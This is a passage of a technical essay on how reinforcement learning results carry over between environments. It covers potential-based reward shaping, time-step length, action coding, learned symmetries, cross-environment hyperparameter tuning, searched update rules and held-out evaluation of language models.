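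Adding a constant to every reward is riskier, because it can change the best policy if the agent influences how long a run lasts. On the cliff walk, each ordinary step has a reward of -1, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If somebody adds 2 to every reward to avoid negative numbers, each ordinary step has a reward of 1, and the best policy is to stay away from the cliff and never reach the goal.

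### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards for progress, because a learner that gets a reward only at the goal may take a very long time to find it. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can go wrong, as with the soccer player that learns to touch the ball repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

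F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back loses it. Over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If the final state has potential 0, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any transformation that is neither potential-based nor positive linear can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

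The guarantee is about the best policy. What happens to learning became clearer when Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One receives the shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but each entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). Suppose that each entry Q′(s, a) of the second learner equals Q(s, a) + Φ(s), and that both take the same action and arrive in s′. The second learner's error is

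r + γ [ max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This is the first learner's error with the shaping reward included, so both tables change by the same amount and the relation still holds at the next step. Within each state, the two tables differ only by a constant. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann policies depend only on the differences between a state's entries, so the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

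For a tabular learner, adding potential-based shaping is the same as changing the starting entries in its table, which are a hyperparameter, so a test without shaping is a test with different settings. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting entries are too low. With optimistic entries in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

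The three-cell strip, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, shows both outcomes. The best possible returns from the three cells are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and a designer who knew them could use them as potentials. Each correct move then earns exactly 0. Moving up from the first cell, out of the wrong exit, earns −0.81, and moving up from the second or third earns −0.171 or −0.19. With these potentials, what a greedy learner with a step size of 1 does depends on its starting entries. If they start at 0, the entry for each wrong move drops below 0 the first time the learner makes it, and the learner never repeats it. If they start at −1 and the learner happens to leave by the wrong exit on its first run, that entry rises to −0.81. The untried alternative is still at −1, so the learner leaves by the wrong exit on every later run.

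*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same dependence in a 25-by-25 grid, again with the optimal values as potentials. Starting the entries at 0 is not ideal there because a correct action only ties with untried actions, so the learner keeps trying those. Starting them slightly below 0 lets the first correct action rise above the rest. Because the starting entries are not always easy to set, the paper adjusts the potential instead.

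It is less clear how far Wiewiora's result extends. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict, because the theorem compares learners that have seen the same sequence of samples. This objection is weak for tabular learners, because one learner is as likely as the other to choose any given action, so both are equally likely to see any given sequence. It is stronger for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and where there is no table entry to which Φ(s) can be added.

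Designers can also use this freedom deliberately. In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) observe that many MDPs rank actions in the same way, but the same algorithm performs differently on them. The methods they study keep adjusting the rewards, without changing which policies are best, until an agent that looks only at the next reward acts optimally. The shaped strip already has this form, since the correct move has the highest immediate reward in every cell. In practice, nobody knows the right potentials in advance, and finding them amounts to solving the task.

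### Shorter time steps

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that Q-learning can fail when a controller chooses actions more often, even though the controller can still do everything it did before. This could happen when faster hardware lets a robot choose an action 50 times a second instead of 10.

One cause, the discount factor γ, is easy to fix. It makes an agent give weight mainly to rewards within roughly the next 1 / (1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, which last 10 seconds at the old rate but only 2 seconds at the new one. Raising γ to about 0.998, the fifth root of 0.99, restores the 10 seconds.

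Even after this correction, a shorter time step makes it harder to learn which action is best. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a for one step and then following the policy, so the choice of a matters less as the step gets shorter. Suppose that steering the wrong way reduces a robot's return by 2 units for every second it lasts. The loss is 0.2 over a tenth of a second and 0.04 over a fiftieth. If a neural network's estimates are off by about 0.1, they can distinguish the right action from the wrong one with the longer step but not with the shorter one. Tallec and colleagues proved that, if the environment is smooth enough, the gap between Q(s, a) and the value of the state itself shrinks in proportion to the time step. In the limit, all actions have the same value, so Q-learning cannot learn which one is best.

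Exploration also fades as the time step shrinks. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and randomly picks left or right at every step typically ends up about 32 centimetres from where it began after one second at 10 steps per second. At 1,000 steps per second, the distance is about 3 centimetres, because more of the random movement cancels out. Tallec and colleagues proved a corresponding result for ε-greedy exploration, showing that as the time step shrinks, the agent's path approaches a single fixed path and it stops discovering anything new.

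They built a learner to avoid both problems, following Leemon Baird's 1994 proposal. It estimates the value of each state separately from the advantage of each action. The advantage is the gap between Q(s, a) and the state's value, divided by the length of the time step, so it does not vanish as steps get shorter. The learner's exploration noise changes gradually instead of being drawn afresh at every step, so a push in one direction lasts long enough to have an effect. The learning step sizes shrink in proportion to the time step. If they shrank faster, the parameters would in the limit never leave their starting values, and if they shrank more slowly, the parameters could grow without bound almost at once.

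Tallec and colleagues compared this learner with DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks, averaging over five runs. With the discount factor corrected for both, the new learner did reasonably well at every time-step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". As the steps got shorter, DDPG did worse on the ant and a running "half-cheetah", and its results became more erratic on the pendulum. Also rescaling DDPG's rewards and learning rates gave slightly worse results than leaving them alone, so adjusting these settings did not fix the problem.

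The remedy also has limits. On the half-cheetah, the new learner was not clearly invariant, perhaps because the cheetah can get stuck in distinct gaits, such as walking on its head, which breaks the smoothness the proofs require. On a pole-balancing task, noise hid any effect. All the learners also kept a fixed number of past experiences for training, which covers less time when steps are shorter, so none of them was strictly invariant. Tallec and colleagues did not test policy-gradient methods such as PPO, so their results don't show whether those methods have the same problem.

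### The coding of actions

The way an environment lists its actions also affects what a learner does. Suppose someone adds a second "down" action to the cliff walk that does exactly what the first one does. The best policy and its value are unchanged, and a homomorphism would merge the two actions. But an ε-greedy learner picks random actions uniformly from the list, so with ε still at 0.1, its chance of a random step down on each square beside the edge rises from one in forty to one in twenty-five. Over ten squares, the share of runs that end in a fall rises from about 22% to about 34%. An earlier finding that Q-learning falls in about a fifth of its runs on this cliff would no longer hold.

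Units matter for continuous actions for the same reason. Many learners explore by adding random noise to each action. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 turns a steering wheel by almost 6 degrees if the action is in radians, but by only a tenth of a degree if it is in degrees. The car may swerve across the road if the action is in radians, while a learner using degrees may never steer enough to learn what steering does.

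As in the heating example, the engineer can avoid both problems with a wrapper that shows the learner one "down" button or converts degrees back to radians. The problem is harder when nobody knows that two presentations are equivalent and the learner has to discover it.

### What deep learners treat as the same

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested which equivalences neural networks learn without being given them. They compared two standard learners, DQN and PPO. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function to steady its updates.

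The task was a maze modelled on one that biologists had used with mice. The agent had to make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal worth a reward of 1, and the learners observed the maze as an image from above. Many places in the maze are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, just as the two ends of the corridor with the charger in the middle are. A tabular Q-learner learned faster when the equivalent places were merged.

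The two networks differed only in their outputs. Each had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and two further layers. Halvagal and colleagues trained each network until it solved the maze consistently. They then recorded its internal activity for every state and measured how similar the activity was between pairs of states.

In DQN, activity was similar for pairs that are equivalent under the homomorphism, but not especially similar for pairs that only share a best action. In PPO, the pattern was reversed. The two kinds of pair overlap too little to explain the result. Of all pairs, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share a best action, and 5% of those that share a best action are also equivalent.

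DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a deep version of Sarsa on a smaller maze. Sarsa is on-policy like PPO but learns values like DQN. Its activity followed DQN's pattern, which suggests that the learning objective matters more. This control isn't completely clean, because they helped Sarsa with a shaping reward based on distance to the goal, which is the same for equivalent places.

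The pattern was weaker outside the maze. Halvagal and colleagues could compare only mirror images in pole balancing and the video game Pong, because nobody can work out the full set of equivalent states. DQN treated mirrored states as somewhat more alike than random pairs, but PPO did not.

Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with and without rotated screen images. Rotating the image changes how the game looks but not how it works, so a tabular learner would treat the two versions alike. DQN's performance was fairly stable, while PPO's was more sensitive to the rotation, so a successful test of DQN on rotated images would be weak evidence about PPO.

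Halvagal and colleagues also trained networks on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, then replaced only the final layers and continued training on another game. Averaged over three runs, DQN finished with a higher score than a fresh network in five of the six pairings of games, although one gain was only 0.01. PPO did so in one of six. DQN gained most when moving from Space Invaders to Breakout, which have the same left-right symmetry (5.45 against 4.15 for a fresh network). It did worst when moving from Space Invaders to Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry (5.89 against 11.78). Many of the smaller differences are within the spread between runs. The experiment tests the reuse of trained networks, so it doesn't show how well either algorithm would do if it started from scratch in a new game. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between a network's internal symmetries and its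 transfer scores as a correlation that still needs a causal test.

They also gave a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a maze as text. Its internal activity grouped places with the same best move however the text was laid out. It clearly grouped equivalent places only when the text drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the same connections in random order. This shows that the format of a task alone can change what a network represents, but it doesn't test a learning algorithm because no training took place.

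### Building the symmetry in

If the designer knows a symmetry, she doesn't have to hope that the learner will discover it. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, a study first released in 2025, build it into the learner's method of generalising. Their learner estimates values with a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that says how much an observation at one state-action pair z′ should influence the estimate at another pair z. They replace it with its average over all the symmetries g in a known set G:

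k_G(z, z′) = (1 / |G|) × the sum of k(g(z), z′) over all g in G

where |G| is the number of symmetries. If the only symmetry besides doing nothing is a mirror reflection, whatever the learner observes on the left affects its estimates on the right equally. The estimates for mirrored situations are then always the same, even after a single observation.

Cioba and colleagues proved an upper bound on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of symmetries, so the eight rotations and reflections of a square reduce it to an eighth. The actual loss need not fall by the same factor, and in the experiments the predicted gap did not always appear in short runs.

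In experiments by Cioba and colleagues, a learner with an averaged, invariant kernel did consistently better than one with an ordinary kernel. One test was Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. In each of 2,000 runs the agent faced the same layout, turned or reflected in one of eight ways. In a harder version, each run had a new random layout. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. The learner with the averaged kernel also lost less reward on a task of placing eight connected units on a grid of 8 by 8 cells.

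This kind of learner is attractive for reuse because it respects the same symmetry that makes the two environments equivalent. If the target environment is a mirror image of the source and the learner has that reflection built in, its behaviour in one mirrors its behaviour in the other, provided that its tie-breaking and other details also respect the reflection. The method needs a lot of computation, which grows with at least the third power of the number of training runs, and Cioba and colleagues had to tune the setting that controls exploration by hand. They leave approximate symmetries to later work.

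Building in a false symmetry does more harm than leaving out a true one. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot builds in the assumption that the left and right side rooms are interchangeable, and then a baby sleeps in the left one. Even if she adds a penalty for waking the baby, the learner will give both rooms the same value, so it can enter both or avoid both, but no amount of further training will teach it to avoid only the left one.

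## Do algorithms and settings chosen on some tasks work on others?

Engineers often move a learner to an environment that is neither equivalent to the old one nor related to it by a known symmetry. They then tend to reason that because the learner did well on other tasks with certain settings, it should do well on this one. Several research groups have tested this reasoning by running the same learners on many tasks. Nearly all of them measured performance, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety.

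### One setting for six small tasks

Researchers usually tune an algorithm separately for each task and report the best result. This shows how well the algorithm can do with the right settings, but an engineer with a new task has not found those settings yet. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing one setting for a whole set of environments instead.

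The researcher first runs the learner a few times, perhaps three, with every candidate setting in every environment. Raw scores are not comparable across environments, since one may give hundreds of points and another only penalties. So she replaces each score with the fraction of all recorded runs in that environment, by any learner with any setting, that scored lower. A run that beats a quarter of the others gets 0.25. She averages each setting's fractions over the environments, picks the setting with the highest average, and runs it many more times, say 100, in each environment. She does these new runs because the setting's first score may have been partly luck.

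Patterson and colleagues tried this with four learners on six small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and a version of the cliff walk. Two were neural versions of Q-learning that differed only in how they handled errors in their estimates. DQN limits the influence of large errors, while DeepQ squares every error. The other two, Q-learning and a relative of Sarsa, used a fixed coding of the states instead of a neural network. To find the right answers, the researchers ran every learner 250 times with every setting on every task, using 48 settings for each neural learner and 72 for each of the others.

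DeepQ looked reliable when its settings were tuned for each task. But with a single setting for all six, it did worse than random actions on the cliff walk and Lunar Lander, because the setting with the best average achieved it at the expense of those two tasks. No single step size let DQN solve every environment, or even most of them, and very few step sizes worked well on both Cartpole and a grid world with puddles. But someone who tested DQN only on Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, three popular small tasks, might have concluded that its step size hardly mattered.

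The 250 runs are also evidence that an average can be a poor guide to individual runs. On Cartpole, with the default settings of a widely used software library, about 70% of DQN's runs scored around 20 and about 30% scored around 250, which averages to about 90, a score that few runs come near. The best step size depends on what the engineer wants. Of four that Patterson and colleagues compared on Cartpole, 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best top runs, 2⁻⁹ the best average, and 2⁻⁷ the fewest disastrous runs. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid disasters would therefore choose a step size four times as large as the one with the best average.

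Most published comparisons rest on far fewer than 250 runs. Patterson and colleagues drew small samples from their data to simulate 10,000 papers that each tuned the learners separately for each task. With three runs per setting, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the four learners incorrectly on Acrobot, and 54% did so on the cliff walk. With 30 runs, the figures were still 22% and 14%. When the simulated papers instead used the cross-environment procedure with three tuning runs, all 10,000 got the overall order across the six tasks right. But Patterson and colleagues accept that their procedure is less reliable for any single task, and engineers usually have only one.

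### How much of a score comes from tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same concern into a number. They first rescale the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. A learner's sensitivity is then the difference between two averages:

sensitivity = average over environments of the best score that any setting gets there − the best average that any one setting gets over all environments

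Suppose a learner has three possible settings and two tasks.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Tuning for each task gives 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The best single setting, C, averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

Someone who reuses a setting from one task will usually lose more than this. Choosing C requires results from both tasks, and a person who has results only from task 1 would pick A and lose 0.5 on task 2. In general, no fixed setting can have an average loss across all the environments in the set below the learner's published sensitivity. A setting tuned on one environment loses nothing there, so its average loss in the others must be higher than that sensitivity.

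Adkins and colleagues measured how sensitive PPO is to four hyperparameters: the step sizes of the policy and value networks, the weight on a bonus for acting randomly, and a parameter that mixes short-range and long-range estimates of the return. They tested all 625 combinations of five values for each, running each combination 200 times on each of five simulated robots. They did the same for six variants of PPO, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

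The variants normalise some of the numbers PPO uses, bringing them to a common scale. One common method takes a batch of advantages, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, advantages of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do advantages of 10 and 30. The size of the rewards then matters less to the update, so one might expect a single setting to work in more environments.

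None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the score and the sensitivity. Compressing the value network's targets lowered the score and may have slightly raised the sensitivity. Normalising the observations may have slightly lowered the sensitivity, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

For reuse, what matters is the score of the best single setting, which equals the score after tuning in each environment minus the sensitivity. Batch normalisation of advantages raised the tuned score by more than the sensitivity, so its best single setting improved. The two other methods, which divide advantages by the spread between high and low return estimates, raised the sensitivity by more than the tuned score, so their best single setting did worse than that of plain PPO. A team that can tune in each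 new environment might still prefer them, but a team that can't is better off without them.

Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four hyperparameters a user has to tune in each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, the score levelled off after three. For others, it kept rising almost linearly with each additional hyperparameter, so tuning only a few was not enough.

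The five robots are similar machines in one simulator, so it is surprising that tuning mattered as much as it did. Leaving out any one robot changed the numbers but mostly left the variants in the same positions relative to plain PPO. A more important limitation for reuse is that Adkins and colleagues discarded any setting with which training broke down in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the other settings over the runs that did not break down. This is reasonable for measuring how well a learner can do, but an engineer who copies a setting into a new environment also gets the runs that break down.

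### Ten methods on 114 datasets

The largest study of this kind concerns offline learning, in which an algorithm trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and acts in the environment only when the finished policy is tested. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets come from continuous control, where an agent moves a simulated robot hand, a walking machine or a ball in a maze. The other half have discrete actions and come mostly from Atari games.

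Omi and colleagues compared ten algorithms. The simplest, behaviour cloning, learns to copy the recorded actions, and a filtered version copies only the higher-scoring recordings. Decision Transformer, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy predict actions with more elaborate networks. BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC learn values, much as Q-learning does, with safeguards against relying on actions that the data don't cover. The researchers ran all ten on the continuous tasks and five on the discrete ones, and tried about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset.

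An offline learner doesn't explore, so these results don't cover falls during training or whether a way of exploring carries over. They do show unusually clearly how settings and rankings carry over.

To find out which hyperparameters matter, Omi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, and expressed it as a share of the total for that algorithm and environment. On the 54 Atari games, the learning rate (the step size of a neural network) came first for every algorithm. On the 57 continuous environments the answer varied:

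| Algorithm | Most influential hyperparameter on continuous tasks |
|---|---|
| ACT, VQ-BeT | learning rate |
| BCQ | discount factor |
| Decision Transformer | number of hidden units |
| ReBRAC | strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the data |
| CQL | threshold for its penalty on optimistic values |
| Diffusion Policy | number of steps used to generate an action |

An engineer who retunes only the learning rate, as many do, would miss the most important hyperparameter for five of these seven algorithms. The most important hyperparameter also changed between environments for the same algorithm. For ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on a kitchen task and two datasets from a simulated humanoid, the number of planned actions the agent carries out before planning again mattered most. Usually one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect, which makes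 tuning easier, but nobody knows which ones they are before running the algorithm in the new environment.

These shares can understate how much a hyperparameter matters, because a rank correlation measures how steadily performance rises or falls as the hyperparameter increases. If the best learning rate lies in the middle of the range and both extremes are equally bad, the correlation is about zero, however much the learning rate matters. Omi and colleagues checked that the leading hyperparameter stayed the same after they dropped the runs at the edges of the ranges, which rules out some artefacts but doesn't solve this problem.

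Omi and colleagues also tested whether good settings from some environments work in others. For each algorithm, they pooled the best tenth of the runs from each training environment and used the median of each hyperparameter as a new default. They then tried the defaults for six of the algorithms in 25 environments not used to choose them. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the average return in the recorded data. They report the average of the middle half of results.

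| Settings | Average of the middle half of scores |
|---|---|
| Existing defaults of the software library | 0.47 |
| New defaults from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuned in each environment | 0.93 |

Borrowed settings therefore recovered half of what full tuning would have gained, without any runs in the target environment. This is the best evidence for reusing settings, but it also shows the limits of reuse. The borrowed settings came from a large collection of tuned runs on many tasks, whereas an engineer usually brings settings from one task.

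### Which algorithm is best

Which algorithm looks best also depends on tuning. Omi and colleagues reran earlier implementations of several algorithms with the published settings, or the nearest available ones, and compared them with their own tuned versions on 49 datasets. IQL moved ahead of BCQ once both had good settings. CQL came last on continuous control and third of five on Atari. BCQ did best on the PointMaze tasks, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze, but did badly on Atari.

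To see whether a ranking carries over, Omi and colleagues grouped the continuous datasets by the source of the recordings: people, scripted controllers, RL agents, a mixture of RL and planning, or cloned policies. They ranked the ten algorithms within each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of algorithms in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

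The average rank correlation between groups was about 0.17. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so two groups typically agreed on the order of about 26 pairs and disagreed on 19, which is not much better than chance. Groups of the same sizes drawn at random agreed a little more, with a correlation of 0.26. ACT came first on recordings of people, Decision Transformer on cloned policies, IQL on RL agents and BCQ on scripted controllers.

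Omi and colleagues interpret this as a difference between sources of data, but in their tables the sources nearly coincide with the types of task. The eight scripted datasets appear to be the eight PointMaze ones, and the six from RL and planning appear to be the six in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The rankings may therefore differ because of the task, the data, or both. Either way, a ranking from elsewhere is weak evidence of how algorithms will compare on a new kind of task with a new kind of data.

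It may be possible to predict a good choice of algorithm from a description of the task. Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on features such as the source of the data and the length of the runs, then tested it on families of environments it had not seen. The three included the best algorithm for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% when the recommendation was the three algorithms that had done best on average elsewhere. A team would still have to train and test the three recommended algorithms on the new task.

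### Update rules found by machine search

Hand-designed update rules usually come with an argument for why they work. Tabular Q-learning has a convergence proof, and a policy-gradient step follows the slope of the expected return. These arguments rest on stated assumptions, so an engineer can ask whether a new environment meets them. Neural networks violate many of the assumptions, so the arguments are only a partial guide for most learners in use. But a rule that a computer found by trying hundreds of variants may have only test scores to support it, and those scores support using it elsewhere only to the extent that the test tasks resemble the new one.

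*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to rewrite working reinforcement learning algorithms. The model proposes code changes to five parts of an algorithm: how it encodes observations, the target it learns towards, how it measures errors in its value estimates, how it improves the policy, and what extra rewards it gets for exploring. A typical search screens about 230 candidate programs in short training runs, gives about 18 of them longer runs, and trains the best five in full. The searches started from PPO, DQN and SAC (which trains a policy alongside two value networks) and improved the average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

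Each winning program was found by a search on one task. To see whether the programs work elsewhere, Li and colleagues took four that had started from SAC and trained them from scratch on nine simulated walking, running and hopping tasks. The scores below are gains over unmodified SAC, on a scale where 1 is roughly the highest expected return, and they exclude the task each program was found on.

| Task on which the search ran | Other tasks improved | Average change | Worst change |
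|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 | −0.082 |
| Walker (walking) | 7 of 8 | +0.097 | −0.207 |
| Quadruped (walking) | 6 of 8 | +0.083 | −0.076 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 | −0.669 |

Three of the four programs helped on most tasks, so the search did find improvements that work on more than one robot. The fourth, the Walker2d program, did serious harm, lowering the score on the quadruped task from 0.932 with plain SAC to about 0.26. All four had improved on SAC in their own tasks, so those results could not have been used to predict which one would fail.

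Li and colleagues give two caveats. Each row describes a single program, so the differences between rows may come more from the programs than from the tasks used to find them. A later search also found a better program for Walker2d, but they did not test it on the other tasks, so the poor result is for the earlier program.

The count of improved tasks also includes the quadruped program's gain of 0.003 on Walker2d. That is about 18 points of return, while the three runs of plain SAC on that task had a standard deviation of 218. The baseline was weak too. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Li and colleagues' own version of SAC reached a return of 5,094 and the best borrowed program reached about 7,400, but an open-source version of SAC with the same network size and settings scored 11,002. An engineer who already uses a good implementation might gain nothing from the borrowed program.

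Chance also affects the results, since each cell has only three runs. One evolved program, tested on its own task of picking up and placing an object, scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random numbers.

Li and colleagues compared the quadruped program with the failed one and made three recommendations for rules meant to work across environments. The first is to tie schedules to the fraction of training completed, since the Walker2d program used fixed numbers of steps. This is sensible when training runs differ in length, but fixed step counts can't explain the failure here, because every run lasted a million steps and a switch at step 300,000 always came 30% of the way through. The other two, avoiding running averages when coding observations and letting thresholds adapt to the size of the errors during training, may have more to do with the failure. Nobody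 has yet tested any of the three by changing only that feature of a program.

Standard SAC guards against overestimated values by using the lower of its two estimates. Many of the evolved programs change how cautious their estimates are during training, but the direction of the change differs between tasks. Programs for walking tasks tend to start with optimistic estimates and make them more cautious, whereas programs for robot arms and driving tend to make them less cautious. A schedule copied from a walking robot to a robot arm would probably change the estimates in the wrong direction. The transfer experiment did not test this kind of transfer because all nine of its tasks involve locomotion.

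Even the change that the search made most often isn't certain to help in a new environment. In 16 of the 17 programs that started from SAC, the search replaced squared errors with a measure that limits the influence of large ones. Limiting large errors also distinguishes DQN from DeepQ, and DQN performed worse than DeepQ in Patterson and colleagues' six small environments. The learners and tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

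Readable code helps when nobody has derived the rule from theory. An engineer can open the Walker2d program, see its fixed step count, and know what might fail in another environment. Other searches produce rules that are neural networks, and the best known of these comes from a 2025 *Nature* paper by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues. "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" reports that the rule beat several leading hand-designed algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it. That is a harder test than moving between similar walking robots, so a good result is stronger evidence. But reading the network won't tell an engineer what the rule assumes about an environment, so for each new kind of task she has only the test results to go on.

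### Learners built to need no tuning

Some researchers aim to design algorithms that work on any task with the same settings. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on runs that the model predicts. It did well with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

One of its devices is a function that compresses large numbers and keeps their sign:

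symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

It turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the networks receive numbers of similar size from games with large scores and games with small ones.

DreamerV3 is strong evidence that the failures of DQN and DeepQ are not inevitable. An engineer who can't tune has good reason to prefer a learner like it to one that needed new settings for every benchmark. But its robustness seems to come from the whole design. When Adkins and colleagues added individual techniques from DreamerV3 to PPO, no variant was both better and less sensitive to its settings. They note that the size of rewards may not differ enough across their five robots for symlog's benefit to be visible.

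A learner that scores well over many tasks can also fail on any one of them. DDPG, an older learner, used one setting on 20 simulated control tasks in its original paper. Patterson and colleagues picked the best single setting for it on 28 such tasks, and concluded that none of the five learners they had studied, including DDPG, did well under their procedure. If a learner's designers chose its setting while looking at some of the benchmark tasks, the remaining tasks are a fairer test of how it will do in a new environment.

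### Finding a representative set of environments

Patterson and colleagues treat the environment as a random draw. If a company sells a heating controller to thousands of households and tunes it on 50 of their houses chosen at random, its average performance in those houses estimates how it will do in the next one. This justifies the choice of setting in advance, at least on average.

Few people have such a sample. The houses would have to come from the same population as the target, and most engineers who move a learner have only one old environment and one new one. If the new environment is the first of its kind, there is no population to sample from. Research benchmarks don't provide such a sample either, because researchers chose the tasks for taking little compute, being popular or being interesting to study, with little regard for how often similar tasks come up in real use.

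Tuning on a small sample of environments can give misleading results. Patterson and colleagues tuned four algorithms on two randomly chosen environments out of six, then ran the chosen settings on all six. Even with 100 tuning runs per setting, the algorithms' ranking changed greatly from one pair of environments to another. With three runs, only about 40% of the simulated experiments found the right ranking, and DQN's likely score on Lunar Lander ranged from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on four of the six environments narrowed the range, but needed so many runs that it saved no computing time. For comparison, an influential proposal for the Atari benchmark was to tune on five of its 57 games.

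Omi and colleagues found the same problem when they chose between algorithms. They drew random subsets of their 57 continuous datasets, and the winning algorithm differed from the winner on the full set in about 25% of subsets of 10 datasets, about 15% of subsets of 20 and about 10% of subsets of 25. By searching among the subsets, they also found some with 10 to 12 datasets, as many as some well-known papers use, on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ came clearly first. An author could therefore make a favourite algorithm win by choosing the datasets, without falsifying any results.

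The setting with the best average score may fail completely in one environment, as DeepQ's did on the cliff walk. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the setting with the best score in its worst environment. The conclusions were similar to those from averaging and varied less between simulated experiments, although results for the neural learners on Lunar Lander remained erratic. This rule suits an engineer who has to avoid failure wherever the learner is used, but it protects only against the kinds of trouble that occur in the set of environments. For example, fifty flats without children would not help the learner learn to stay out of a baby's room.

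### Unseen problems for language models

Developers of language models face a related question, which is whether the policies they train will work on new problems. In a common form of training, the environment is a collection of problems, and the model earns a reward for each correct answer. The developers train on part of the collection, test on the rest, and take a good score on the unseen problems as a sign that the model's skill will carry over.

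In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how informative this test is. They trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 with an RL method called GRPO, once on the training problems and once, deliberately, on the test problems. A model trained on the test problems should score much higher on them, and the researchers measured this advantage as a share of that model's score.

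With reinforcement learning, practising on the test problems instead of the training problems gave an advantage close to zero on all four benchmarks, and never more than about 1%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 74.0% either way. With ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, it scored 23.6% after practising on the training problems and 64.2% after practising on the test problems.

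Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are so alike that unseen problems are no longer a real test. The training method may also be part of the explanation. The model scored 68.8% on MATH before RL and 73.6% after RL on a tenth of the training problems. Even after training on the test problems themselves, it got a quarter of them wrong, so this kind of training seems to teach the model little about particular problems. If so, the gap in scores between seen and unseen problems would vanish even on a well-designed benchmark.

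Under either explanation, a good score on held-out problems shows that the policy works on the collection they came from, but it is poor evidence that the policy will work on a different one. Chen and colleagues report that their models struggled with problems from other distributions and with counterfactual versions of problems.

A difference in difficulty alone can keep a model from doing well on new problems. Chen and colleagues sorted the MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, and the gap widened as the problems got harder. Averaged over all five levels, the five models had almost the same score. A team whose users mostly ask hard questions could therefore choose a model that serves them badly if it relied on that average.

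## Does safe behaviour carry over along with competence?

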